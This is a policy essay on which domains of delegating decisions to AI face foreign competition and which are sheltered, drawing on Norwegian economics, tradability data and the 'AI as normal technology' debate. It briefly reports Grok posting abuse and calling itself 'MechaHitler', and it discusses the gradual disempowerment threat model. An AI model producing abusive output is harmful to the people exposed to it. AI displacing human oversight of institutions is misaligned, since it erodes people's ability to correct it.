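# Which domains of delegation to AI are exposed to international competition and which are sheltered

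## What makes a domain exposed or sheltered

International competition strongly affects some activities and barely affects others. A carmaker with higher costs than its foreign rivals loses sales to them, but a town planning office that takes twice as long as its counterpart across the border loses no applicants to it, because nobody can get a permit for a house in Bergen from an office in Sweden. Many arguments that societies will hand more and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems are based on the idea that whoever holds back loses to a rival who does not. If such rivals exist in every domain, a democracy that wants to keep human judges, caseworkers and nurses needs an agreement with other countries first. If they exist only in some domains, it may have a good deal of room to act alone.

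*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of human work by AI, with no takeover. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end that need. Competition explains why people who see this coming would not simply decline: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The paper also lists incentives that need no foreign rival, such as cheaper administration, but a parliament could refuse each replacement if the threat of displacement did not make it necessary.

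In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This objection should be strongest in sheltered domains, where opponents can succeed without putting their country at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Delegation by itself is also not disempowerment. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it.

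### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. It has four degrees: the system advises, drafts for approval, decides subject to appeal, or decides without human review. A welfare claim can be processed in any of these ways.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, to review, but staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

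Nevada has gone a step further by using AI to draft decisions for a person to approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that reads the record of an appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and writes a ruling, which a state employee called a referee must sign. The tool takes about five minutes, and checking its draft takes another ten to thirty. A person working without it takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. Catching the errors depends on how carefully the referee reads, and a computer scientist who reviewed the contract for the newspaper worried that reviewers would trust the tool too much. If referees sign drafts without checking them, the system is in effect deciding appeals without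 any change in the rules.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how the two highest degrees, deciding subject to appeal and deciding without human review, can be hard to tell apart. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income. From April 2022, the rules allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the results of automated bank and database checks as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). These checks matched records and were far cruder than current AI, but the division of authority is the same. One check looked for any bank deposit, so a loan, or money held for a relative, could count as income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Refused applicants could appeal, but the High Court found in January 2025 that the appeal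 repeated the same faulty checks, Daily Maverick (2026) reported, so the system came close to deciding without human review. The court struck the rules down, and the state took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026.

Foreign competition drove none of these three schemes. South Africa does not compete with other countries for grant applicants, yet it automated more thoroughly than Britain or Nevada and saved billions of rands.

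Official rules already sort delegation in roughly this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Canada's federal directive on automated decisions covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. At the directive's two highest levels of impact, a human must make the final decision, so AI may draft a decision but not make it. Researchers who study AI agents tend to use other scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels for the user's role. At one level the user is a collaborator who can take over at any point, and at the top level the user is an observer with an emergency off switch. This scale suits software that works for the person using it, but a benefit claimant is not the user and cares most about whether a human will hear the appeal.

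### The Norwegian origin of the two terms

The terms "exposed" and "sheltered" come from Norwegian economics. Norway's Central Bureau of Statistics introduced the distinction in its *Economic Survey 1962*. In 1966, a committee of three economists, chaired by Odd Aukrust, built it into a model for that year's negotiations over wages and farm prices.

Aukrust's *Inflation in the Open Economy* (1977) defines exposed industries as those that face strong competition from abroad, because they either export most of what they make or compete with foreign goods at home. These include mining, shipping and most manufacturing. Sheltered industries, which include construction, power generation and most services, sell at home "relatively free of foreign competition". Under the Norwegian classification of the time, exposed industries produced about 30 percent of net national product and employed some 22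 percent of the labour force. Aukrust admits that no clear line divides the two groups and that model builders have to draw one somewhat arbitrarily.

According to a footnote, shelter can come from the physical nature of the product or from government protection. A barber has to be in the same room as the customer, and only a new technology could change that, whereas a rule that only nationally licensed lawyers may plead in court lasts until the legislature repeals it. According to the same footnote, sheltered firms may still compete with each other on price, but as a group they don't lose their market to foreigners when they all raise prices together. A private nursing home, for example, competes with the one down the road, but a national law can bind both of them, which it could not do with a rival abroad.

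Aukrust separated exposed from sheltered industries mainly because their firms can respond differently when costs rise. The world market largely sets the price of an exposed firm's output, so the firm has to absorb a cost increase through lower profits and perhaps lower production, while a sheltered firm raises its prices. Norwegian accounts for 1953 to 1973 are consistent with this. The share of profits in sheltered industries' income moved only moderately around a slow downward trend, while in exposed industries it swung much more sharply.

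The same reasoning applies to AI. If foreign manufacturers cut their costs by delegating work to AI and the world price falls, a manufacturer that keeps people in those jobs has to sell at the new price with its old costs. Sooner or later it must delegate the work too or shrink, and it could lose its whole market. A sheltered organisation that keeps people in the same kind of job can pass the extra cost on to its customers. Aukrust was writing about industries that sell something, but the reasoning extends to organisations that don't, such as courts, where taxpayers cover the extra cost.

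An exposed domain is an activity in which those who do not adopt AI can lose customers, capital or territory to foreign rivals. A sheltered domain faces little foreign competition because of its physical nature or legal protection, though it may still face domestic competition.

### Why sheltered domains still feel foreign competition

Shelter from rivals is not shelter from costs. Aukrust's model traces a path from world markets into industries that never meet a foreign competitor:

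1. World prices and the exchange rate fix what exposed industries can charge. Together with their productivity, this determines how much they have to divide between wages and profits.
2. The more they have to divide, the higher their wages go.
3. Wages in sheltered industries follow, because of market forces or because unions bargain for equal treatment.
4. Sheltered industries set their prices to cover those wages, less whatever their own productivity growth saves.
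5. Both sets of prices, plus the prices of goods not produced at home, make up the national price level.

Foreign competition in exposed industries puts indirect pressure on sheltered domains through wages. In Norway, output per worker grew by 6.3 percent a year in exposed industries and 2.4 percent in sheltered ones between 1957 and 1969. If world prices stay constant and profit shares hold, wages in both can rise by 6.3 percent a year. Sheltered industries cover 2.4 points of that through their own productivity growth and must raise prices by about 3.9 percent a year to cover the rest. Better machinery in a shipyard therefore makes a haircut more expensive, an example of what economists call cost disease.

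Aukrust thought the evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the chain was good. He had much more doubt about step 2, because profits in exposed industries fluctuated too much for wages to be tracking them year by year, and he defended it only as a loose long-run tendency. This doubt matters for AI because if the gains go mostly to the owners of exposed firms, wages there need not rise, and then the chain would not raise pay for nurses and teachers. Aukrust also wrote that the model does not apply when exchange rates float, as many now do. A floating currency breaks the tie between world prices and domestic ones, but it may not break the tie between an engineer's wage and a nurse's, since both work in one national labour market. Sheltered industries are also not always slow to improve. Inland transport in Norway was sheltered but kept pace with many exposed industries.

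### How economists measure tradability

Economists today more often ask whether an activity is tradable, meaning that someone can produce it in one country and sell it in another. Customs records help answer this for goods but not for services, so Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, look at where people work inside the United States, an idea they take from the economist Paul Krugman. Every town has divorce lawyers and day-care providers because they have to be near their customers, while insurance clusters in Hartford and futures trading in Chicago, where firms sell to customers elsewhere. A service that clusters must be selling to other regions, and if Americans can sell it to other regions, they can perhaps sell it abroad.

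Jensen and Kletzer estimate how tradable an industry is using a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It compares each region's share of the industry's jobs with its share of demand for what the industry produces. A value near zero means that the jobs are spread out just as the customers are. They classify industries below 0.1 as nontradable, and about 36 percent of industries fell below that line in data from the 2000 census, including hospitals, schools, nursing homes and child care.

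The measure makes manicurists look tradable because they cluster in big cities. It also makes casino supervisors look tradable, though nobody can move a job on a gaming floor in Atlantic City overseas. A more serious problem is that the measure infers trade between countries from trade between American regions. Collins (2010), in *Comment on "Measuring Tradable Services"*, points out that state bar exams and medical licensing rules affect where American professionals work, but mean something very different across a national border. The problem is clearest for legal occupations, where Jensen and Kletzer's method classes 96 percent of employment as tradable. Azenui, Hlatshwayo and Spence (2025), in *Economic Tectonics*, start from the same method but concede that it captures domestic tradability better than international. After checking trade statistics, they adjust it and give legal services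 a tradability of zero.

Collins also notes that services cross borders in four ways: electronically, by the customer travelling, by the supplier travelling, or by a foreign company opening a branch. Geographic concentration is most informative about electronic delivery, which is the route a foreign AI service would take. But a country that looked only at electronic delivery would miss other foreign competition, such as a foreign chain buying up its clinics.

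Subject to those cautions, Azenui and colleagues find that nontradable sectors had 77 percent of US employment and 68 percent of real value added (output minus purchased inputs) in 2023. About 27 million of the 28 million jobs the economy gained between 1998 and 2023 were nontradable. The remaining 23 percent of employment is close to Aukrust's 22 percent for exposed industries in Norway half a century earlier, though the methods differ too much to draw conclusions from the similarity. By either measure, most people work where no foreign competitor can directly take their customers.

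The boundary between exposed and sheltered domains depends on how it is measured, and it can move. Gervais and Jensen (2013), in *The Tradability of Services*, estimated trade costs for each industry and found that counting tradable services nearly doubles the international exposure of the US economy. Azenui and colleagues say telemedicine could make medical care more tradable, though they expect such shifts to be slow, largely because of regulation. They also searched news articles from 1995 to 2022 for mentions of cross-border activity in mostly nontradable industries and found little change, but the search ended just as AI systems that can do professional work at a distance were arriving.

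### Customers, capital and territory

Tradability is about customers, so it is a bad measure of how exposed the military is to foreign competition. Azenui and colleagues give government a score of zero, and soldiers work for the government, so armies count as nontradable, just as land registries do. Jensen and Kletzer's method classes the military as tradable, but only because bases cluster in certain places. Neither classification is based on the reason armies face foreign competition.

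Direct pressure is the loss a non-adopter suffers to a foreign rival in the same activity, and it takes three forms. Customers leave when a foreign producer offers the same thing cheaper or better. Investors move their capital when they expect a higher return elsewhere, which can happen even when a firm's customers are content. A state loses territory when a rival state has the stronger force. Higher prices or taxpayer money cannot make up for that loss afterwards, and it may be permanent.

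The table sorts seven domains by direct pressure alone. This first classification still has to be tested against wages, taxes, remote delivery, adversaries that use AI, ageing and imitation. The tradability scores come from Azenui and colleagues and are for the nearest American sector, with 100 meaning fully tradable.

| Domain | Direct pressure on a non-adopter | Main source of shelter | Tradability score | First classification |
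|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded industry | Customers leave, and capital may follow | Little, apart from tariffs and transport costs | 100 (manufacturing) | Exposed |
| Capital markets | Capital leaves, and so do customers for financial services | Some national regulation | 68 (finance and insurance) | Exposed |
| Militaries | Territory is lost | None in the activity itself | 0 (government) | Exposed |
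| Public administration | None | Law: residents cannot choose another state's offices | 0 (government) | Sheltered |
| Courts | Little or none | Law: jurisdiction | 0 (government) | Sheltered |
| Local services | Little | Physical nature, and licensing in the professions | 0 (construction, legal services), 1 (education), 15 (retail) | Sheltered |
| Care | Little or none | Physical nature | 2 (health care and social assistance) | Sheltered |

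## The view that one country can limit delegation alone

If no foreign rival can take a domain's customers, capital or territory, a democracy may not need other countries' agreement to keep people in charge of it. It could adopt a unilateral limit, meaning a law, budget rule or labour agreement that restricts delegation in that country alone. For example, a parliament might require that a person decide every planning appeal. Decisions might then take longer, but applicants could not go to another country for them.

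The case also rests on the claim that mostly the same people bear the burden of a limit and benefit from it. With human caseworkers, the residents who wait longer and pay more tax are mostly the same residents who get a hearing from a person. That hearing is worth no less to them if a foreign government automates its own offices, so voters can weigh it against the longer waits and higher taxes, as they would with smaller school classes, whatever other countries choose. Climate change, by contrast, calls for treaties because a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets a small share of the benefit, so each country would rather leave the effort to others.

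### Why accidents at home do not start an arms race

The best-known version of this reasoning is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when organisations use a system, not when a laboratory builds it, and that organisations change slowly. They then ask whether competition will push companies, and after them governments, to deploy AI with too little oversight.

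Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition often leads companies to neglect safety. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once did so because workers and customers bore the consequences. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same process in self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind the more cautious Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

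Countries have no regulator above them, but the harm from careless AI adoption falls mainly on the country that allows it. If a country lets hospitals use an unsafe diagnostic tool, its own patients suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries" over adoption.

They leave out military AI because they say it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, and they treat cyberattacks on other countries as misuse rather than accidents. They also concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. American talk of a race with China was about building models and had not led to a comparable rush to adopt them.

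Talk of an AI race has entered debates over domestic regulation. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe an industry campaign for a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, which supporters called important in the race with China. Arbel and Tokson object that such language replaces the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls the arms-race metaphor misleading for countries other than the United States and China, and harmful to their interests. Even a misleading metaphor can influence legislators, however. Milner and Solstad's research on earlier technologies also links faster adoption to stronger rivalry between states.

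Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about safety rules, and they would not always welcome extending their argument to limits on delegation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time but criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where the consequences fall still carries over, since a country may be able to limit delegation even when doing so is unwise.

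### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for AI accidents in ordinary use is nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, to which AI is often compared. States raced to build nuclear weapons because each state's arsenal threatened the others. Nuclear power had no such race, since a country was no less secure when its neighbour had more reactors. The people who lived with the risk of accidents were also voters, and in many countries their backlash severely held back the industry.

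The example fits sheltered domains well. Power generation was on Aukrust's list of sheltered industries, and a country that gave up cheap nuclear electricity could pay for another source of power. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply to the essay, comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. It lists the sabotage of existing nuclear power among past decisions that people now regret. If this is right, democracies kept up a costly restriction for decades, and foreign competition did not force them to drop it.

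A reactor, however, is a much easier target for opponents than software. It needs a site, a licence and years of construction, while a caseworker can open a chatbot in a browser. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists AI's intangible software, the speed of AI progress and the dominant role of private companies among the standard differences between the two technologies. In an essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves point out that controls on nuclear weapons worked as well as they did because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

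This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop AI from spreading, but a smaller one for a state that only wants to limit who decides. The state can legislate that a building permit or a benefit refusal has no legal force until an official has made the decision, and it doesn't have to find every copy of a model to do so. The law can therefore control the two highest degrees of delegation, where the system itself decides, much better than it can control whether the official asked a chatbot for advice.

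### An exporter and an administration

Limiting delegation has different costs in exposed and sheltered domains, as some invented figures show. Suppose an exporter makes a product for 100 and sells it for 108, earning 8 a unit. A foreign rival delegates work to AI, cuts its unit cost to 75 and sells at 90. If the exporter keeps its price, it loses its customers. If it drops its price to 90, it loses 10 a unit, so on a million units a year a profit of 8 million becomes a loss of 10 million. The rival earns 15 a unit and can cut its price again. The exporter's government could cover the loss with a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to grow with each cut.

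Suppose a country's public administration costs 8 percent of GDP, and by year ten AI could do the same work for 25 percent less. Forgoing that saving would cost 2 percent of GDP that year, or about sixteen months of growth in an economy growing by 1.5 percent a year. If the possible saving grows evenly from zero, limiting delegation costs 0.2 percent of GDP in the first year and a total of about 11 percent of one year's GDP over the ten years.

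A country can choose to pay that, although it is a lot of money and there are better uses for it. The administration still exists in year eleven, by which time the exporter may have closed.

A limit may also cost less than the full 2 percent, because it need not forbid all delegation. Nevada's referees, for example, still have to sign the rulings that AI drafts for them. A rule that allows AI drafts but requires a person to decide gives up only the further saving from removing that person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring human approval for every decision will either turn into a rubber stamp or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". In a sheltered domain, no foreign office can outcompete the one with human referees, so the rubber stamp is the bigger worry.

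The calculation omits some drawbacks of limiting delegation. A slow permit office delays an exporter's new factory as well as a family's home extension, so some of the harm falls on exposed domains. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if the public sector moves too slowly, less accountable private providers may take over basic government functions. People already ask chatbots to explain tax and welfare rules because governments offer little similar help. Keeping AI out of the benefits office could therefore leave claimants relying on a company's AI for that guidance.

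### Harms that are local but hard to trace

For local accidents to restrain a government, its voters have to notice them and know what caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this doesn't always happen, and they give social media as an example. Researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to users, and regulators have been slow to act. When a self-driving car hits someone, by contrast, the cause is fairly clear and the company's reputation suffers at once.

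Errors in public administration fall between the two. Each person who wrongly loses a benefit sees one refusal, and only someone with access to many cases can see the pattern. In South Africa the harm was entirely domestic, but the High Court did not rule against the automated grant checks until almost three years after the rules took effect. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to notice, because it need not involve any accident. A benefits system could make fewer errors every year while the number of people who understood it well enough to change it kept shrinking.

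Even a visible failure may not stop people from using an AI. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the AI on Elon Musk's social network, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. AI failures at a benefits office may provoke more anger, though, because claimants, unlike Grok's users, can't choose to go elsewhere.

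Other critics doubt that the harms will stay local. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Cotra and Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries less about the slowest adopters than about where explosive consequences will appear first, especially from illegitimate uses that regulation does not restrain. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related argument that a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Both are strong objections to a general slowdown, but they have little bearing on a rule that a person must decide planning appeals, since such a rule does not help a foreign attacker or keep AI from the people who defend the country's networks.

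### If the savings keep growing

The 25 percent saving is the least certain number in the calculation. If AI could eventually run the administration for 75 percent less, the same limit would cost 6 percent of GDP a year and be an obvious target in the first budget crisis. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. If it does, the forgone saving approaches the entire wage bill.

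Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to remain valuable as people move into specifying, checking and controlling what AI systems do. The economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan add, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), that AI can develop in directions other than full automation. Tools that make a caseworker better at the job would shrink the gap between what a limit allows and what it forbids. Both answers are plausible for the next several years, but neither guarantees that the gap stays small.

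The two camps agree on this point more than their titles suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor, three AI Futures Project forecasters and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, discusses "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. All six accept that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, AI will not be a normal technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends his framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He has therefore stated a condition under which the argument for affordable limits would expire. Strong AGI could also make a country rich enough to bear the higher cost, but only if its government could tax the gains.

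In the same joint statement, all six authors oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over government decisions. The forecasters think their position might change once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe. For now, people who disagree about much else in AI's future would support a limit on the highest degree of delegation.

### Fast progress and slow offices

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would take decades to spread through the economy. Some of their best evidence came from sheltered domains. They had compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. They also cited a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent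 of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replied that this evidence came from the most conservative users, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. It said that doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and that in one survey 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". They said that many of the doctors in such surveys were using AI to transcribe notes, and that the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 percent in a year.

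AI has progressed faster in 2026 than the signatories of the joint statement expected. They predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which contradicts that forecast if mathematics counts as science. Adoption has also been fast in the trades closest to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 percent of its own code. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan had said that his views would change substantially if AI companies began deferring to AI across broad areas, including purchasing and moving large sums of money. Writing code is only one such area, though it makes up a large part of those companies' work.

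Elsewhere the evidence is closer to what he and Kapoor predicted. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026) found average growth and unemployment below 5 percent in the United States in May. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. That month, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

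It is therefore no longer safe to assume that adoption will be slow everywhere. But the claim that the most aggressive users set the pace is weakest in sheltered domains. A hospital that automates early puts pressure on others only if patients can go there, and a foreign tax office puts none on the one at home. Faster adoption makes a limit harder to keep for other reasons. While offices are slow to change anyway, a limit forbids little that they would otherwise do, and it costs almost nothing. Once working systems are on sale, keeping the limit means giving up a saving that is visible in the budget. Staff can also start using AI before parliament has written a rule, and an official who has relied on a chatbot's advice for two years may keep relying on it after the rule arrives.

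## The view that rivalry between states reaches every domain

On this view, competition takes place between whole countries, so no domain stays sheltered for long. A state pays for its army and diplomacy from what the whole country produces, including the work of its hospitals, schools and permit offices. If a rival frees labour from these sheltered domains and uses it elsewhere, the rival grows stronger. A state with a slow tax office may therefore lose out, even though its taxpayers don't move to a faster office across the border.

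### Why states copy their rivals

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic account of this pressure in 1979. No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself. A government may ignore what its rivals do, but if they become much stronger, they can attack it or get their way by threatening to. Other governments notice and copy whatever made the winners strong. Waltz therefore expected states to compete in increasingly similar ways, even if their cultures and political systems stayed different. He modeled this on the way markets drive out inefficient firms, though he pointed out that states disappear far less often than firms.

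The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses similar reasoning in a theory of technology he calls "military-economic adaptationism". A society can combine its machines and institutions in many ways, but economic and military competition narrows its options. If a combination leaves a society poorer or weaker than its rivals, the society will tend to change it or lose to them. Under this theory, a country could keep human caseworkers instead of AI for a while, but not if doing so made it much weaker.

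Dafoe does not think this holds everywhere. The most important condition is the scale of analysis. Someone who compares many societies over centuries may find that competition left those societies few options, while someone who studies one town or one decade may find people making real choices about how to use a machine, and both can be right. The theory could correctly predict how all countries will run their benefits offices in two hundred years and still give a parliament little guidance on the next twenty. A limit that lasts through several changes of government falls between those scales, where the theory is hard to apply.

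History is also more varied than a strict version of the theory would allow. *No True Scotland*, from the blog criticalmaas, collects examples of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths are viable than people naively assume. But many premodern societies had little contact with distant rivals, so they are weaker evidence about the present.

### Why clinics and offices could matter to national strength

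Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) connects national strength to ordinary workplaces. In older theories, a country rises by dominating a few leading industries, such as textiles or chemicals. Ding argues that its rise depends more on how quickly it spreads general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses in most of the economy.

The roundtable reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describe Ding's main cases. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led the world in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. American productivity surged in the 1990s, and Japan never caught up. Ding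 gives much of the credit to training systems that produced many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

If he is right, a country's having the best AI laboratory cannot make up for clinics and offices that AI has not changed. Most people work in sheltered domains, so AI could hardly transform the economy without reaching those domains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a similar view of AI in general in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that "successful AI adoption will be a determining factor in national strength".

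Keeping people in charge could cost enough to matter to a defence ministry. In the invented example of a public administration, the cost reached 2 percent of GDP by the tenth year, the same share that NATO asked its members to spend on defence until 2025.

Ding's argument is about how widely people use a technology, and a country can use AI in every domain while leaving some decisions to people. For example, a clinic can run every scan through an AI system and still have a doctor make the diagnosis. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to keeping AI out of clinics than to requiring a doctor's decision. Hendrycks and colleagues' own proposals for competitiveness focus on weapons, chip factories, immigration of AI scientists and legal rules for AI agents.

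Governments also block useful technologies in the middle of a rivalry. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen fault Ding for paying too little attention to such "political firewalls". Their example is the effort by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy, which might become a general-purpose technology. Competition with China did not prevent that effort. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, complains more broadly that the book leaves out politics and its trade-offs.

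### Two centuries of technology adoption

The best statistical evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They studied why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Their data cover twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from about 1820 to 2008, with more than 90,000 observations. The technologies include railways, ships, telephones, tractors, electricity, steelmaking processes, computers and the internet. For each technology, they measured yearly growth in units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of track, until the technology became outdated.

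They expected adoption to be faster when power was spread more evenly among states, because governments then face more rivals who might challenge them. They measured the spread of power using an index of each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. A standard formula converts these shares into a concentration score for each year by summing their squares, subtracting 1/n (where n is the number of states), dividing by 1 − 1/n and taking the square root. If four states had 25 percent each, the score would be 0. If one had 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it would be 0.6. The actual score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

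A formal model explains why concentration should matter. A government chooses a level of support, s, for a new technology. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government money or political support to block it, and consumers offer the same to let it in. The country may then get into a dispute with another state, in which the technology makes it stronger. In equilibrium the government picks the s that maximises

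3V(s, τ) + f(s) + c(s)

where V is the expected payoff from disputes, and f and c are what the technology itself is worth to firms and consumers. V counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses. The intensity of competition, τ, is the probability of a dispute divided by the spread of strength among states. When τ rises, extra strength is worth more to everyone, firms have less reason to resist, and the government supports the technology more.

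The data fit this prediction. When the concentration score fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected adoption rate rose from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year, an increase of about 31 percent. The relationship held for both major and minor powers, so it is not limited to great powers in an arms race.

The 90,000 observations are weaker evidence than they sound, because every country has the same concentration score in a given year. Milner and Solstad also ran a worldwide test with one observation for each of 188 years, in which concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption. The estimated effect shrank by about a third once they controlled for the world's average level of democracy, which suggests that some of the original relationship reflected other changes over time. A version in their *Online Appendix* that allows for the previous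 year's adoption implies that the same fall in concentration raises worldwide adoption by only about 0.3 percentage points in the first year, rising to about 1.4 points after several more years.

Causation could also run in the other direction, since new technology changes which states are powerful. Milner and Solstad found that past concentration helped predict adoption, at lags of up to four years, beyond what past adoption already predicted, while past adoption did not help predict concentration. They acknowledge that this shows which change came first but cannot prove causation. The result held when they removed each country's own resources from its score, and when they dropped steel and energy, which are close to being technologies themselves. Another worldwide change could still have driven both concentration and adoption. The opening and closing of world trade is an obvious candidate,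 and their controls do not include it.

The Swedish case study makes the causal story more believable. By 1853 Sweden's parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and a count had tried and failed to build them with private money. Then the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. Parliament soon approved large public investments, and Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. A naval engineer planned the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 percent of government revenue. Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, so the war changed how much this mattered to them.

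### From railways to courts

Sweden overrode strong domestic opposition to railways even though it was not under attack, which casts doubt on the idea that a parliament can simply refuse AI. But Milner and Solstad explain waves of technology adoption over time, and they say they do not try to explain why some technologies spread faster than others. Their result therefore does not show whether rivalry pushes states to use AI in family courts as strongly as it pushed Sweden to build railways.

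Their model gives a reason to doubt that rivalry reaches every domain. In the model, rivalry affects the government's choice only because the technology makes the country stronger in a dispute. If an AI judge adds nothing to that strength, V does not change with s, and the choice depends entirely on what people at home want. Weapons and military command are at the other extreme. Using AI in a benefits office is in between, because the money saved could pay for something that does add strength.

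Milner and Solstad tried to check whether strategic usefulness matters by dropping televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign power. The relationship became about 20 percent stronger, as they had expected. The check is not convincing evidence that limits are more feasible in sheltered domains. According to the *Online Appendix*, the relationship became even stronger when they dropped cars, trucks, ships and aircraft, which are plainly useful in war. Television also spread widely during the Cold War, when power was highly concentrated, so timing alone might explain why it did not fit the pattern.

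They also measured the adoption of physical technology, which is some distance from delegation. They left out changes in management practices, which are closer to a decision about whether an official or an AI system rules on a claim. A court can put a computer on every desk, and so raise its country's adoption figures, without giving up any of its judges' authority. The larger dataset they drew on includes medical procedures, which would have come closer to testing a sheltered domain, but none of these are among the twenty technologies they studied.

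Nineteenth-century East Asia offers more direct evidence that rivalry can change public administration. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) starts from the idea that a threatened state needs an efficient bureaucracy to raise the resources for a strong military. Japan modernised its state after 1868, while Qing China failed to. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng likewise find that geopolitical concerns decisively shaped state building in the two countries. Tax collection therefore had no lasting shelter from military rivalry. But these governments could barely raise enough money to defend themselves, and a modern democracy that already collects a large share of national income gains much less military strength from a faster tax office.

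### How severe the punishment is, and how slow

China suffered severely for falling behind, losing a series of wars and ceding Taiwan to Japan in 1895. Even so, the Qing dynasty lasted for seventy years after Britain first defeated it in 1842. A rich democracy with nuclear-armed allies has less to fear. Germany, for example, lost no territory because its public offices were slow to digitise. For such a country, falling behind is more likely to mean lower relative income, less influence and greater exposure to economic threats. Those are real losses, but voters can decide to accept them.

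They may also take a long time to arrive. Drezner points out that if Ding is right, the causes of a shift in power begin decades before the shift itself, further ahead than even far-sighted politicians have reason to look. In the invented example, the limit slowed growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Over thirty years, that would leave the economy about 6 percent smaller relative to a rival with no limit. A gap of one percentage point a year would leave it about 25 percent smaller, which could matter a lot to a great power, though a small member of a strong alliance might get by.

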